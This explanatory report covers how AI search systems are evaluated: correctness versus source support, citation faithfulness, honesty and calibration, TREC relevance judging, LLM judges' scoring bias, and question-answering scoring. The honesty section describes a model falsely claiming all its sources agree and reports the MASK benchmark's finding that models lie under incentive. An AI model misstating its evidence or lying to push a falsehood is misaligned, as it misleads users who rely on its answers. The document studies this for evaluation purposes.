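# Evaluating the Honesty and Source Faithfulness of Language Models Used as Search Systems

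## What a search answer can get right or wrong

An AI search system is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that retrieves documents and writes an answer from them, usually with citations. Google's AI Overviews, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity all work this way. The user gets a few paragraphs instead of a page of links. Those paragraphs may be false, the cited pages may not support them, and the wording may be more certain than the evidence allows.

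Information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search, has a standard method for testing systems, which *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) traces to the 1960s. People judge which documents in a fixed set are relevant to each of a set of questions, and researchers check whether the system finds those documents. A written answer can draw on the right documents and still misreport them, so it needs further tests.

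### From a query to a cited answer

A user enters a query, and the system may add queries of its own, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model also searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. A search engine ranks pages from its index, and the system selects passages from the top pages and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from the question and the passages. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation.

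*Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (Gienapp, Scells and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systems that retrieve first and then write from systems that write first and then look for pages to back the text. Google's AI Overviews retrieve first and cite last, according to Google documentation reproduced in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026). The model composes a response from search results, then "cites and links to the pages that support the information in the response". Which links appear also depends on quality signals from search ranking, the layout of the screen and the variety of sources. A link under an AI Overview therefore marks a page that Google's systems matched to the text, which may not be the page the text came from.

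Gienapp and colleagues divide a search into four steps: wording the query, selecting sources, reading them, and combining what they contain. With a ranked list of links, the reader chooses which results to open, looks at who published them, notices when two disagree and decides which to believe. An AI search system selects, reads and combines the sources itself. Readers can still open the links, and Google urges them to on its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, where it warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

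Written answers are also harder to test than ranked lists. Documents in a ranked list exist before the search, so researchers can judge them once and reuse the judgments, while a written answer may be new text every time. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) proposes checking both the retrieved results and the finished answer. Checking the answer measures the combined effect of every step, but it can't by itself show which step caused an error, because poor retrieval, a bad choice of passages and inaccurate writing can all produce the same wrong sentence.

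### One question, two passages, five answers

Suppose someone asks when the Fenwell footbridge opened. (The town, the bridge and the sources are invented.) The system retrieves two passages. One, from the town council's site, is "The footbridge opened in May 1931." The other, from an anniversary article in the local Gazette, is "Walkers have used the footbridge since it opened in 1913." The true year is 1931, and the Gazette's writer swapped two digits. Only the engineer's log in the town archive can settle the date, and it is not online. The council owns the bridge, so a careful reader would lean towards 1931 without being sure.

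Here are five answers the system might give, with the cited source in parentheses.

| Answer | True? | Does the cited page back it? | Are both dates there? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1931 (Gazette). | Yes | No | No | No hedge |
| It opened in 1913 (Gazette). | No | Yes | No | No hedge |
| It opened in 1931 (council). | Yes | Yes | No | No hedge |
| It undoubtedly opened in 1931 (council), although the Gazette has 1913 (Gazette). | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too strong |
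| It probably opened in 1931 (council), although the Gazette has 1913 (Gazette). | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fits the evidence |

Relevance is a property of the passages. An assessor (a person who judges documents or answers) would mark both passages as relevant despite the Gazette's error, because both bear directly on the question. A system could therefore get full marks for retrieval here and still give the wrong year.

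A statement is factually correct if it is true, whatever the cited source contains. It is supported to the degree that the cited document backs it. The answer "1931 (Gazette)" is true but unsupported, because a reader who clicks the link finds 1913 and cannot tell that the answer was right. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) describes the gap between correctness and support as acute in long answers, which testers cannot score by matching them word for word against a stored correct answer.

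The answer "1913 (Gazette)" has the opposite problem. It accurately copies a misprint, so anyone who only compares it with the cited page will accept it. For this reason, Gienapp and colleagues treat agreement with the sources separately from factual correctness. They also observe that fact-checking is so hard that testers often ask only whether a statement has a reliable reference. This works as long as the reference is right. Support is the main measure of source faithfulness, which is whether an answer represents its sources accurately, so this answer scores well on support even though the date is wrong.

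Coverage is how much of the information the reader needs is in the answer. "1931 (council)" is true and supported, but it omits the fact that a published source disagrees. If testers decide that a good answer should include both the council's date and the Gazette's conflicting one, this answer has one of the two.

Improving support and improving coverage can require different changes to a system. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, had one small language model write cited briefs on 63 research questions and varied how much of each retrieved source the model received. When the model received 1,500 characters per source instead of 400, the share of cited claims that an automatic judge found supported by their sources rose from 0.45 to 0.58. The briefs still cited only about 40% of the papers they should have, because the retrieval step had missed more than half of them. The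 experiment used a single model on a laptop, so its figures are no guide to commercial systems. But in any system, giving the model more text per page cannot help it cite a page that the search never found.

Hedging is wording that tells the reader how certain a statement is. "Undoubtedly 1931" gives the correct year, but nothing in the two passages justifies "undoubtedly". The answers with no hedge have a milder form of the same fault, because leaving out the Gazette also hides the reason for doubt. This omission is an error in both coverage and hedging, so a tester who scores them separately has to decide which score it should lower.

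### Did the cited page shape the answer?

Source use is whether a cited document influenced the answer. It is the hardest of these properties to observe because the answer can read the same whether or not the document influenced it. The model may have learned the bridge's opening date during training, produced "1931" from memory, and then cited the council's page because it gives the same year.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model can produce "Berlin" from memory and then cite a page that names Berlin as the capital, or one that only praises the city's nightlife. The paper's standard for a good citation, which it calls citation faithfulness, requires that the document support the statement and also have a causal effect on it. Other researchers use "faithfulness"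 to mean support alone.

Wallat and colleagues collected short phrases that Command R+, a 2024 model from Cohere, had written with citations. They pasted each phrase, without its context, into a different document and ran the question again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random one, and 57% of the time when the system had classed it as relevant but had not cited it before. So the model could cite a document because it contained a matching phrase, even when the document contained no real evidence. The test is weaker evidence that the answers came from memory, because it assumes that inserting a document doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. The researchers acknowledge that they did not verify this.

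Support is enough for a reader who only wants to confirm the year. Source use matters to a reader who treats the citation as an account of how the system reached its answer, and it also matters when a page changes. If the council corrected its page, a system that relied on the page should change its answer or turn to other evidence, while a system that answered from memory might give the same answer as before.

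### Honest and mistaken

A search system is honest if it doesn't overstate its confidence, its evidence or how much it searched. Suppose a system retrieves a Gazette article that gives 1913 as an opening date, but answers "It opened in 1931; every source I found agrees." The year is right, but the answer is dishonest because the claim about the sources is false. If the search had returned only the Gazette article, the answer "The Gazette gives 1913; I found no second source" would be honest even though the year is wrong.

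Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, similarly define honesty as making claims in proportion to their justification. On that definition, a model that is usually right can still be dishonest, and an occasional error doesn't make a model dishonest. The study scored 14 models, with retrieval switched off, on questions whose answers the models were unlikely to know. Scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, where 1 is the maximum, although almost all the models were very good at reading a fact from a supplied document. One reason to hold systems to this standard, given in *Truthful AI* (2021), is that full honesty may be achievable, whereas it is extremely difficult to make many statements without ever being wrong.

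A stricter definition of dishonesty depends on what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, count a model as lying when it contradicts its own belief to make someone accept a falsehood. They first give the model an incentive to state something false, then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms and take consistent answers as its belief. Among 27 models of that period, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). However, researchers may not be able to determine what a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research aims, describes honesty as "operationally undefined" wherever researchers lack insight into what a model assesses to be true.

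A search system's logs can show which searches ran and which passages came back, so a tester with access to them can check claims about evidence and searching without any theory of what the model believes. Confidence is harder to check, because a tester cannot tell from one answer whether "probably" was the right word. Testers need many answers to measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often statements are correct.

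### Precision, recall, kappa and tau

Suppose five pages on the web give an opening date for the bridge, and the system returns four pages, including three of those five. Precision is the share of returned pages that are relevant, here 3/4, or 0.75. Recall is the share of relevant pages that the system returned, here 3/5, or 0.60. Returning every page on the web would raise recall to 1 but reduce precision to almost zero.

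The same arithmetic works for citations. If an answer has five statements and four citations, and three of the citations each support a different statement, citation precision is 0.75 (three of four citations) and citation recall is 0.60 (three of five statements). Definitions vary. Chaganti computes citation precision as the share of cited sources that appear on a list of the right sources, and measures support separately.

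Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. Two assessors label ten pages, and each marks two as relevant. They agree on one relevant page and seven irrelevant ones, so their labels match on eight pages out of ten. That sounds good until one works out that two people marking a fifth of the pages at random would match 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most it could have been:

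κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same systems. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. If people rank four systems as Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, and an automatic judge swaps Birch and Cedar, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* reports a tau of 0.92 between an automatic scorer's ranking of 41 question-answering systems and the ranking from the official human judgments. If there were no ties, the two rankings ordered about 33 of the 820 pairs differently.

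### Ranking systems and measuring one system

A language model can judge the relevance of individual documents poorly and still rank search systems well. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) compared relevance labels from GPT-3.5 with human ones. Agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.26, yet the same system came top under both. Errors on single documents partly cancel when averaged, and if they affect every system about equally, the ranking stays the same, though the scores may change. Rahmani and colleagues compared 42 sets of automatic labels and found that many ranked systems consistently but differed in how high they scored them. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that language models tend to be more lenient than people when judging relevance, which inflates the scores.

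Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the arithmetic. Their example is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If θ is the share of a system's answers that are right, the judge's expected score is

0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

With this judge, a system that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, one that is right 60% of the time scores 66%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The scores rank the systems correctly, but all three are wrong, and the gaps between them are too small. Scores are too high for systems that are right less than 75% of the time and too low for those that are right more often. Someone who knows the judge's two error rates can calculate a system's true accuracy by subtracting 0.3 from its score and dividing the result by 0.6. Estimating those rates requires a sample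 of answers that people have also labelled.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge can even rank systems in the wrong order if it errs differently on different systems. Suppose one system writes so fluently that the same judge accepts half of its wrong answers. If this system is right 50% of the time, it scores 70%, higher than the system that is right 60% of the time and scores 66%.

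A high tau can hide a large error in one system's score. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examined a comparison of 75 systems in which automatic and human rankings had a tau of 0.89. Some of that agreement came from very weak systems, which are easy to tell from the rest; without the bottom 15, tau fell to 0.84. One system scored 0.81 with the automatic judge and 0.63 with people. That gap might be acceptable to a researcher sorting 75 systems into a rough order, but it would have badly misled someone deciding whether to rely on that system.

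## Test collections and human relevance judgments

### From Cranfield to TREC

The standard way of testing search systems developed at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, where the librarian Cyril Cleverdon was comparing methods of indexing scientific papers. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) describes his first large experiment, which used a collection of 18,000 papers and 1,200 questions, each with one particular paper as its target. A search succeeded only if it found that paper; finding another that would have served the searcher equally well did not count.

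Cranfield II, from the early 1960s, was smaller and more thorough. For about 200 recent papers, Cleverdon asked the researchers who wrote them to write down the question behind each paper and rate each of its references for relevance to that question on a scale of 1 to 5. The references supplied the document set of 1,400 titles and abstracts. Students checked every document against each of about 220 questions, and the researchers judged any additional documents that the students thought were relevant.

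Cleverdon kept relevance judging under central control because of problems in an earlier test. In the 1950s, two groups had tested rival library catalogues on the same 98 requests, each judging relevance for itself. Their judgments differed so much that they complicated the comparison.

Cranfield II had the three parts of every later test collection: documents, topics (statements of what someone wants to know) and relevance judgments. Other laboratories adopted the method, but according to Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, researchers were growing dissatisfied with it by 1990. Groups used different collections and measures, and operators of commercial search systems doubted that results from so few documents would hold for their own much larger collections. In 1991 the US defence research agency DARPA asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build a large collection. NIST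 proposed sharing it with everyone and holding a workshop around it. The first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) took place in November 1992, and the conference has run every year since.

### How TREC makes a collection

A standard TREC collection contains 50 topics and 800,000 to a million documents, which in the early years were mostly news articles. NIST's assessors write candidate topics, test them on the documents, and reject those with too many or too few relevant results. Each topic has a short title, a one-sentence description and a narrative that explains what counts as relevant. For a topic on how foreign textile imports affect the US textile industry, the narrative specifies that dyeing, spinning and research count as part of the industry.

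Participating groups load the documents into their own systems and submit a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents for each topic. A run is the set of one system's lists for all the topics.

Judging a million documents for one topic would take a person about four working years at two judgments a minute, the rate that Sanderson cites for TREC. TREC therefore uses pooling, which Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen proposed in 1975. NIST takes the top 100 documents from each run, removes duplicates, and gives the pool to one assessor, usually the person who wrote the topic. The assessor sees the documents in order of their identification numbers, with no indication of which system found them or how high it ranked them. TREC counts documents outside the pool as not relevant.

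Judging relevance by hand is still a lot of work. *Incremental Test Collections* (Carterette and Allan, 2005) lists 129 runs and 86,830 judgments for the eighth TREC, with 4,728 of the judgments being "relevant". Sanderson estimates that judging for the main task takes about 75 person-days in a typical year.

NIST then scores each run. A common measure is average precision, which rewards a system for placing relevant documents near the top. For each relevant document in the list, one takes the precision down to that rank, adds these figures up, and divides by the number of relevant documents known for the topic. If the known relevant documents are two, and a system ranks them first and fifth, then

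average precision = (1/1 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.70

The mean over all topics is the run's score.

Anyone can reuse relevance judgments. A researcher who builds a new system years later can run it on the same topics, look up each returned document in the old judgments, and compute a score within minutes. This reuse provides most of a test collection's practical value, but it is also the source of most of the difficulty with written answers.

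### How much assessors disagree

One person judges which documents are relevant to each topic. To see how much the judgments depend on that person, researchers have a second person judge the same documents. They often report overlap, which is the number of documents both people marked relevant divided by the number at least one of them marked relevant. The two assessors in the earlier kappa example gave matching labels to eight pages out of ten, but their overlap is only 1/3 because they agreed on just one of the three pages that either had marked relevant.

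Real assessors do about as badly. Lesk and Salton (1968) compared the judgments of the people who wrote 48 queries with those of subject experts, on a collection of 1,268 abstracts, and found an overlap of about 0.3. Yet three configurations of a search engine ranked in the same order whichever set of judgments they used. Three configurations is a small test, but Cleverdon found the same stability with the several sets of judgments for Cranfield II, and later work tried many more systems.

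The most influential study is by Ellen Voorhees of NIST, published as Voorhees (1998) and at greater length as Voorhees (2000), *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. She obtained three independent sets of judgments for 48 topics from the fourth TREC. Choosing one of the three for each topic gives 3⁴⁸ possible complete sets. She sampled these, ranked the submitted runs under each, and compared the rankings. She also compared NIST's judgments for the sixth TREC with a set from the University of Waterloo. Overlap between sets of judgments was around 0.4. Kendall's tau between the rankings ranged from 0.89 to 0.95, according to Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues (2016), *Assessors Agreement*. A tau of 0.89 means that two rankings order about one in eighteen pairs of systems differently.

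Those topics came with detailed narratives, and the assessors only had to choose between relevant and not relevant. In newer collections, assessors often see only a short query and have to assign a grade. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment under these conditions. Eight retrieval researchers re-judged passages for the 43 topics of TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, with two researchers per topic and four possible grades.

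Overlap fell to 0.15, less than half of what Voorhees had found. Much of that drop comes from the finer scale, on which adjacent grades count as disagreement. When Parry and colleagues merged the four grades into two, overlap between the original and new judgments rose to between 0.45 and 0.48, close to the older figures. Tau was 0.90 when they mixed old and new judgments and 0.88 when they ranked systems on the new judgments alone. The older result therefore held up on shorter documents and with newer kinds of system.

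The researchers also asked the assessors to write down how they understood each query. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one assessor imagined someone wondering how a sibling's condition would develop. The other imagined a medical reader who already knew the terms and wanted only the link between them, so this assessor rejected nearly everything. The query fits both readers, so the disagreement was not due to carelessness.

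### Why the rankings hold

The ranking of systems can stay the same when assessors disagree, partly because the same assessor judges every system on a given topic. Suppose a strict assessor replaces a lenient one and accepts half as many documents from every list. One system's precision falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and another's from 0.50 to 0.25, so their order doesn't change.

Assessors also differ in ways that help one system on one topic and hurt it on the next. Suppose that changing the assessor typically moves the gap between two systems by 0.20 on a single topic, in a random direction. Random shifts partly cancel, and the typical shift in an average over n topics is smaller by a factor of √n. With 50 topics it is

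0.20 / √50 ≈ 0.03

A shift of that size will almost never reverse a true gap of 0.10 between the systems, but it could easily reverse a gap of 0.02. Tau can therefore be high even when systems of nearly equal quality change order a good deal. Lesk and Salton gave another reason rankings change little: their assessors disagreed mostly about documents far down the list, while the usual measures depend heavily on the top documents, which tended to resemble the query closely and were easy to judge.

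Disagreement between assessors can change how systems rank if it consistently favours one kind of system. Palotti and colleagues studied a collection of health searches whose official judgments came from paid medical students. Swapping one paid student's labels for another's hardly affected the ranking of 42 runs (tau 0.90 to 0.95). Labels from unpaid medical students, who worked in class under time pressure and without training, changed the ranking more (tau 0.64 to 0.81, depending on the measure), as did laypeople's labels (0.67 to 0.75). The unpaid students tended to judge whether a page matched the words of the query, but the task was to judge whether it fitted the patient's case and pointed to the right diagnosis. Averaging over more topics would not remove this difference, because it is in the same direction each time.

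An earlier study by Bailey and colleagues, summarised by Palotti and colleagues, found much the same. Replacing the people who wrote the topics with other experts barely changed the ranking (tau about 0.95), but replacing them with non-experts lowered tau to around 0.7. The finding that assessors are interchangeable therefore applies to people who have comparable knowledge and understand the task in the same way, a condition that is hard to meet for answers about medicine or law.

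### What the pools miss

Pooling leaves relevant documents unjudged. Donna Harman of NIST had assessors look at the documents ranked 101 to 200 in early TREC runs, just below the pooling cut-off. They found 11% more relevant documents for the second TREC and 21% more for the third.

Missing documents can distort a comparison, as the average precision example shows. The system there ranked the two known relevant documents first and fifth and scored 0.70. Suppose an assessor now judges the document it ranked third, which was outside the pool, and finds it relevant. The score becomes

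(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.76

A second system also ranked the two known relevant documents first and fifth but did not return the new one. Its score drops from 0.70 to 0.47 because there are now three relevant documents to find. Before the extra judgment, both systems scored 0.70.

Zobel (1998) tested whether this harms systems that did not contribute to the pool. For each run, he removed from the judgments the relevant documents that only that run had contributed, then ranked all the runs again. The excluded runs moved little in the rankings. Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, summarizes his results as showing that the missing documents were spread fairly evenly across systems, though very unevenly across topics. If every system loses about the same number of relevant documents, comparisons between them remain fair.

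Later researchers made the test harder. A group often submits several similar runs, so deleting one run's unique documents leaves in place the documents contributed by the group's other runs. Büttcher and colleagues removed whole groups, and the effect was still fairly small. They then removed the documents found only by manual runs, in which people had helped with the searching. This simulates a much better system arriving after the judging is over, and it changed the ranking of the affected runs somewhat. In 2010, Sanderson knew of only one real run that a collection would have scored badly if the run had not been in the pool.

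Most relevant documents in that run's collection contained a word from the topic's title, but many of the relevant documents the run found did not. Voorhees's *Building Reusable Test Collections* explains why this bias toward title words is more likely in larger collections. Documents containing the title words rank highest in most lists. In a small collection, there are few enough of them that the top 100 also includes relevant documents with other wording, but in a large one they fill all 100 places, and a system gets no credit for finding relevant pages by meaning rather than by shared words. According to Parry and colleagues, NIST now discourages use of its 2021 Deep Learning collection because the document set had grown so much that pooling bias became a concern.

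Voorhees distinguishes a fair collection, which has no bias against the systems that helped build it, from a reusable one, which is also fair to later systems. Finding more relevant documents does not guarantee either. Some newer methods save effort by directing assessors to whichever run has been producing relevant documents. On one topic with 324 relevant documents, a single run had 98 of them in its top 100. Such a method took a third of the relevant documents it found from that run, which biased the collection against the other runs. A smaller, unbiased sample would have been better.

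One system can be badly misplaced even when the overall ranking barely changes. TREC built a collection on COVID-19 in several rounds during 2020. Voorhees scored the 143 first-round runs twice, once with the first round's judgments and once with the second round's added. Tau between the two rankings was 0.95, but one run fell 33 places when she ranked by precision in the top five results.

### Topics, mistakes and worn-out collections

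Fifty topics is not many. Sanderson cites an analysis by Bodoff and Li that found topics were the largest source of differences in TREC scores, so a system that does well on one set of 50 may do worse on another. The same judging effort can cover more topics if the pools are shallower, and in one large trial, about 250 topics with 20 judgments each made the best use of that effort. Voorhees worried that shallow pools would make collections less reusable, but a later study found the loss was smaller than feared. Commercial search companies already had much larger internal collections, of 2,000 to 16,000 queries.

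Assessors also make plain mistakes. Disagreement between two people can't show how often either is wrong, because each may have a defensible view of the topic. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, instead looked for near-identical documents that the same assessor had judged for the same topic. Among pairs in which the assessor called at least one document relevant, the labels conflicted in 15% to 24% of cases, depending on the collection. The rate would be lower if it included pairs in which the assessor rejected both documents. In one web collection, pairs with matching labels were on average 207 documents apart in the judging order, while pairs with conflicting labels were 457 apart. Assessors' standards seem to drift as they work through a long pool. Scholer and colleagues suggest planting duplicates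 in future pools as a check, which would be just as easy to do with generated answers.

A test collection can also become less useful as systems improve. Parry and colleagues turned their new assessors' grades into rankings and scored them against the original judgments, as if the assessors were search systems. They used nDCG@10, which is higher when highly relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results and has a maximum of 1. The best human ranking scored 0.81, and the strongest language-model rankers at the time already scored between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored 0.90 would match the original assessors' opinions better than other careful people do, and it is hard to see how that would help anyone else who typed the query.

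Language-model rankers, and smaller models trained to imitate them, also moved more in the rankings than other systems under the new judgments, often for the worse. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of tuning on one popular collection has fitted systems to the way its assessors interpreted the queries, though the evidence is indirect. They attribute some of the movement to certain models' sensitivity to the order in which they receive the passages. Either way, a system's lead on a heavily used collection needs to be confirmed with new judgments.

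### Relevant and wrong

Assessors making traditional relevance judgments do not consider whether a document is true. This did little damage for most of TREC's topics, but in health searches a persuasive page about a useless remedy is worse than no page. TREC ran a track on this problem, called the Decision track in its first year and the Health Misinformation track from 2020. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) describes two tasks in the 2020 edition, which were to find every harmful document on a topic and to rank helpful documents above harmful ones.

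The 2021 edition had 50 topics, each a question about a treatment, such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?" The organisers settled each answer in advance from a credible medical source (for ice on burns, the answer is no). Under the instructions in TREC (2021), assessors judged whether each page would be useful to someone with that question, whether it supported or discouraged the treatment, and how credible it was. They were not to consult the organisers' answers. The organisers later checked whether each page's position on the treatment was correct.

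*Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, 2021) combines labels for usefulness, correctness and credibility into one order of preference. Very useful, correct and highly credible pages come first. Useless pages rank above all incorrect ones, and incorrect pages from highly credible sources come last because readers are most likely to believe them. Each run gets two scores, one for how closely it matches the ideal order of helpful pages, which should be high, and one for how closely it matches the order of harmful pages, which should be low.

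| Run | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| Keyword search, reordered by a neural ranking model | 0.195 | 0.153 |
| Reordered using the correct answer | about 0.298 | about 0.040 |

Plain keyword search matched the harmful order slightly better than the helpful one. The neural model was much better at finding helpful pages but also brought up more harmful ones. On the ordinary test of relevance, it would have looked like an improvement. The big reduction in harm came from runs in which people had rewritten the question to fit the known answer, which a public search system doesn't have. For 2022, the organisers withheld the answers until after the evaluation and added a separate task (TREC, 2022) in which systems had to predict yes or no for each question and attach a score between 0 and 1.

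The extra labels took so much work that NIST's assessors finished only 35 of the 50 topics, even though the pool included only the top 20 documents from each run. Three of those topics had no harmful documents, so the 2021 results are based on the other 32. The answer key reflects the organisers' understanding of medical practice at the time, so it can become outdated as medical advice changes.

### What carries over to written answers

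Researchers can still test the retrieval part of an AI search system as they always have, because it returns documents, but good retrieval is only a rough guide to the quality of the answer. In *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?*, Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write answers from retrieved passages and then grade them against answers written from all the relevant passages. The rank correlation between these grades and the best of several retrieval measures ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the data and how many passages the model received. The model's grades agreed well with the researchers' grades on a sample of 96 answers, so poor grading is unlikely to explain the weak correlation.

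A more basic limit is that the absolute value of a score is "not meaningful", as Voorhees writes in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, because it changes with the assessor and with the documents. Scores from two different years of TREC therefore can't be validly compared. To measure their progress, the developers of SMART, a long-running research system, kept a frozen copy from each of eight years and ran all of them on every year's collection. The latest versions scored about twice as high as the earliest. This is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show how often a user's search will fail.

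People who rely on written answers need to know how often those answers fail. Stable system rankings do not show this, whether the judges are people or models. Measuring an error rate requires an explicit standard for what counts as support and evidence that assessors apply it consistently.

Estimating an error rate also takes a suitable sample of questions. With 5 wrong answers out of 50, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 4% to 21%; with 100 out of 1,000, it runs from about 8% to 12%. These intervals apply only to questions like those in the sample. TREC discards topics with too few relevant documents because they do little to distinguish between systems. But real users often ask such questions, and these are the questions on which a system should admit that it found nothing.

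Reusing judgments is the hardest part to carry over to written answers, since the wording may be new each time. If assessors have approved "It opened in 1931", citing the council's page, and another system writes "Walkers have crossed it since the early 1930s", citing the Gazette, no stored judgment applies. Counting unjudged documents as bad works because nearly all documents are irrelevant to any given topic, but doing the same with written answers would count every new sentence as bad, including the correct ones.

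Testers can keep a record of what a right answer must contain. *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear* (2023) does this with 100 topics from the 2021 and 2022 Health Misinformation tracks. The researchers asked ChatGPT each question, requested a yes or no with an explanation, and compared the verdict with the track's answer key. They did not need the old document judgments. However, the key covers only the verdict, so a correct "no" with a false explanation is scored as fully correct.

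## Early question-answering tests: support, confidence and missing answers

In 1999 TREC added a question-answering track to test systems that return answers instead of documents. By 2002 the track's assessors were checking whether a cited document supported each answer. The scoring also rewarded systems for listing their most reliable answers first and for recognising questions that the documents could not answer.

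### One answer, one document

In the track's first three years, a system could return up to five extracts for each question. It scored 1 if the first extract contained an answer, 1/2 if an answer first appeared in the second, and so on. *Evaluating the Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2003) gives an example of how little this demanded. Asked which US river is known as the Big Muddy, one system returned "the Mississippi" and another returned "Known; Mississippi; US,; Minnesota;Gulf Mexico", and the assessors accepted both.

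The rules for 2002 were much stricter. Each system had to return exactly one response to each of 500 questions, with no human help. A response was either "NIL", which meant that the collection contained no answer, or an answer with no extra text, accompanied by the ID of one document that supported it. Each system also had to rank its responses from most to least confident.

The questions came from search-engine logs, with the spelling and grammar corrected. All called for a short, definite answer, such as a name, date or quantity. The collection contained about 1,033,000 news articles from the Associated Press, the New York Times and China's Xinhua agency.

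Most systems also used the web, and some found an answer there first and then looked for a news article to return with it. *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources* (Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin, 2004) describes an MIT system that did this with dictionary definitions in the 2003 track. It took a term's definition from the Merriam-Webster website and searched the collection for sentences that shared its keywords. For "What is feng shui?" it found an article that quoted Webster's. The assessors judged whether such an article supported the answer, but they could not see whether the system had taken the answer from it.

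### Four labels

Assessors gave every answer one of four labels. The examples below use the Fenwell footbridge again. The council correctly dates the bridge to 1931, but the Gazette wrongly gives 1913.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The string has no correct answer, or doesn't respond to the question | "1913", citing the Gazette |
| Not supported | The answer is correct, but the document doesn't support it | "1931", citing the Gazette |
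| Not exact | The answer is correct and supported, but the string has extra words or lacks part of the answer | "The footbridge opened in May 1931", citing the council |
| Right | The string is exactly a correct answer, and the document supports it | "1931", citing the council |

Only answers labelled "right" counted towards the score, so a true answer with the wrong document earned no more than a false one. Researchers could still use the labels to count true but unsupported answers separately. The labels did not distinguish between a misprint that a system copied faithfully and a date that it made up, because both counted as wrong.

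Judgments of exactness were partly subjective. NIST's guidelines allowed "Mississippi river" for the Big Muddy question, even though the word "river" was redundant. But an answer that included a justification was not exact, even if a reader might have found it useful, so nearly every sentence that an AI search system writes today would fail this rule.

### Confidence as an order

The 2002 track scored each run with a new measure, the confidence-weighted score. Its purpose, according to Voorhees (2003), in *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*, was to test "a system's ability to recognize when it has found a correct ...". For each position in the system's ordered list, one takes the share of responses down to that position that are right. The score is the average of these shares over all Q questions:

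score = (1/Q) × Σ (number right in the first i responses) / i, for i from 1 to Q

If a system answers five questions, gets three right and lists those three first, it scores

(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3 + 3/4 + 3/5) / 5 = 0.87

If it lists the same three answers last, it scores

(0/1 + 0/2 + 1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 5 ≈ 0.29

A right answer in first place raises all five fractions, while one in last place raises only the fifth.

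One 2002 run answered 19 fewer questions correctly than another (54.2% against 58.0%) but scored higher because it ordered its responses better. To decide the order, almost all systems considered the type of question, since some types are easier than others, and a few groups trained their systems on questions and answers from earlier years.

The score depends on both accuracy and ordering. If responses are listed in random order, the expected score equals the share that are right. An IBM system reported in NIST's *Proceedings* for 2002 scored 0.455 with 29% of its answers right. Random order would have given it about 0.29 and perfect order about 0.65, so the system got a little under half of the possible gain from ordering.

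The confidence-weighted score does not measure calibration. Two systems that give the same answers in the same order get the same score, even if one system's probabilities fall from 99% to 95% and the other's fall from 80% to 40%. If 60% of the answers are right, the first system is badly overconfident and the second is about right on average. The order also doesn't help someone who asks a single question, because they see one answer and not its place in a list of 500.

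### How well the assessors agreed

To check the new task, Voorhees had three assessors independently judge every question. The runs had produced 15,948 distinct answer-document pairs, and the assessors disagreed about the label for 1,886 of them, or 11.8%. This rate is low because most responses were obviously wrong. The assessors disagreed about half of the 3,725 pairs that at least one of them labeled something other than "wrong".

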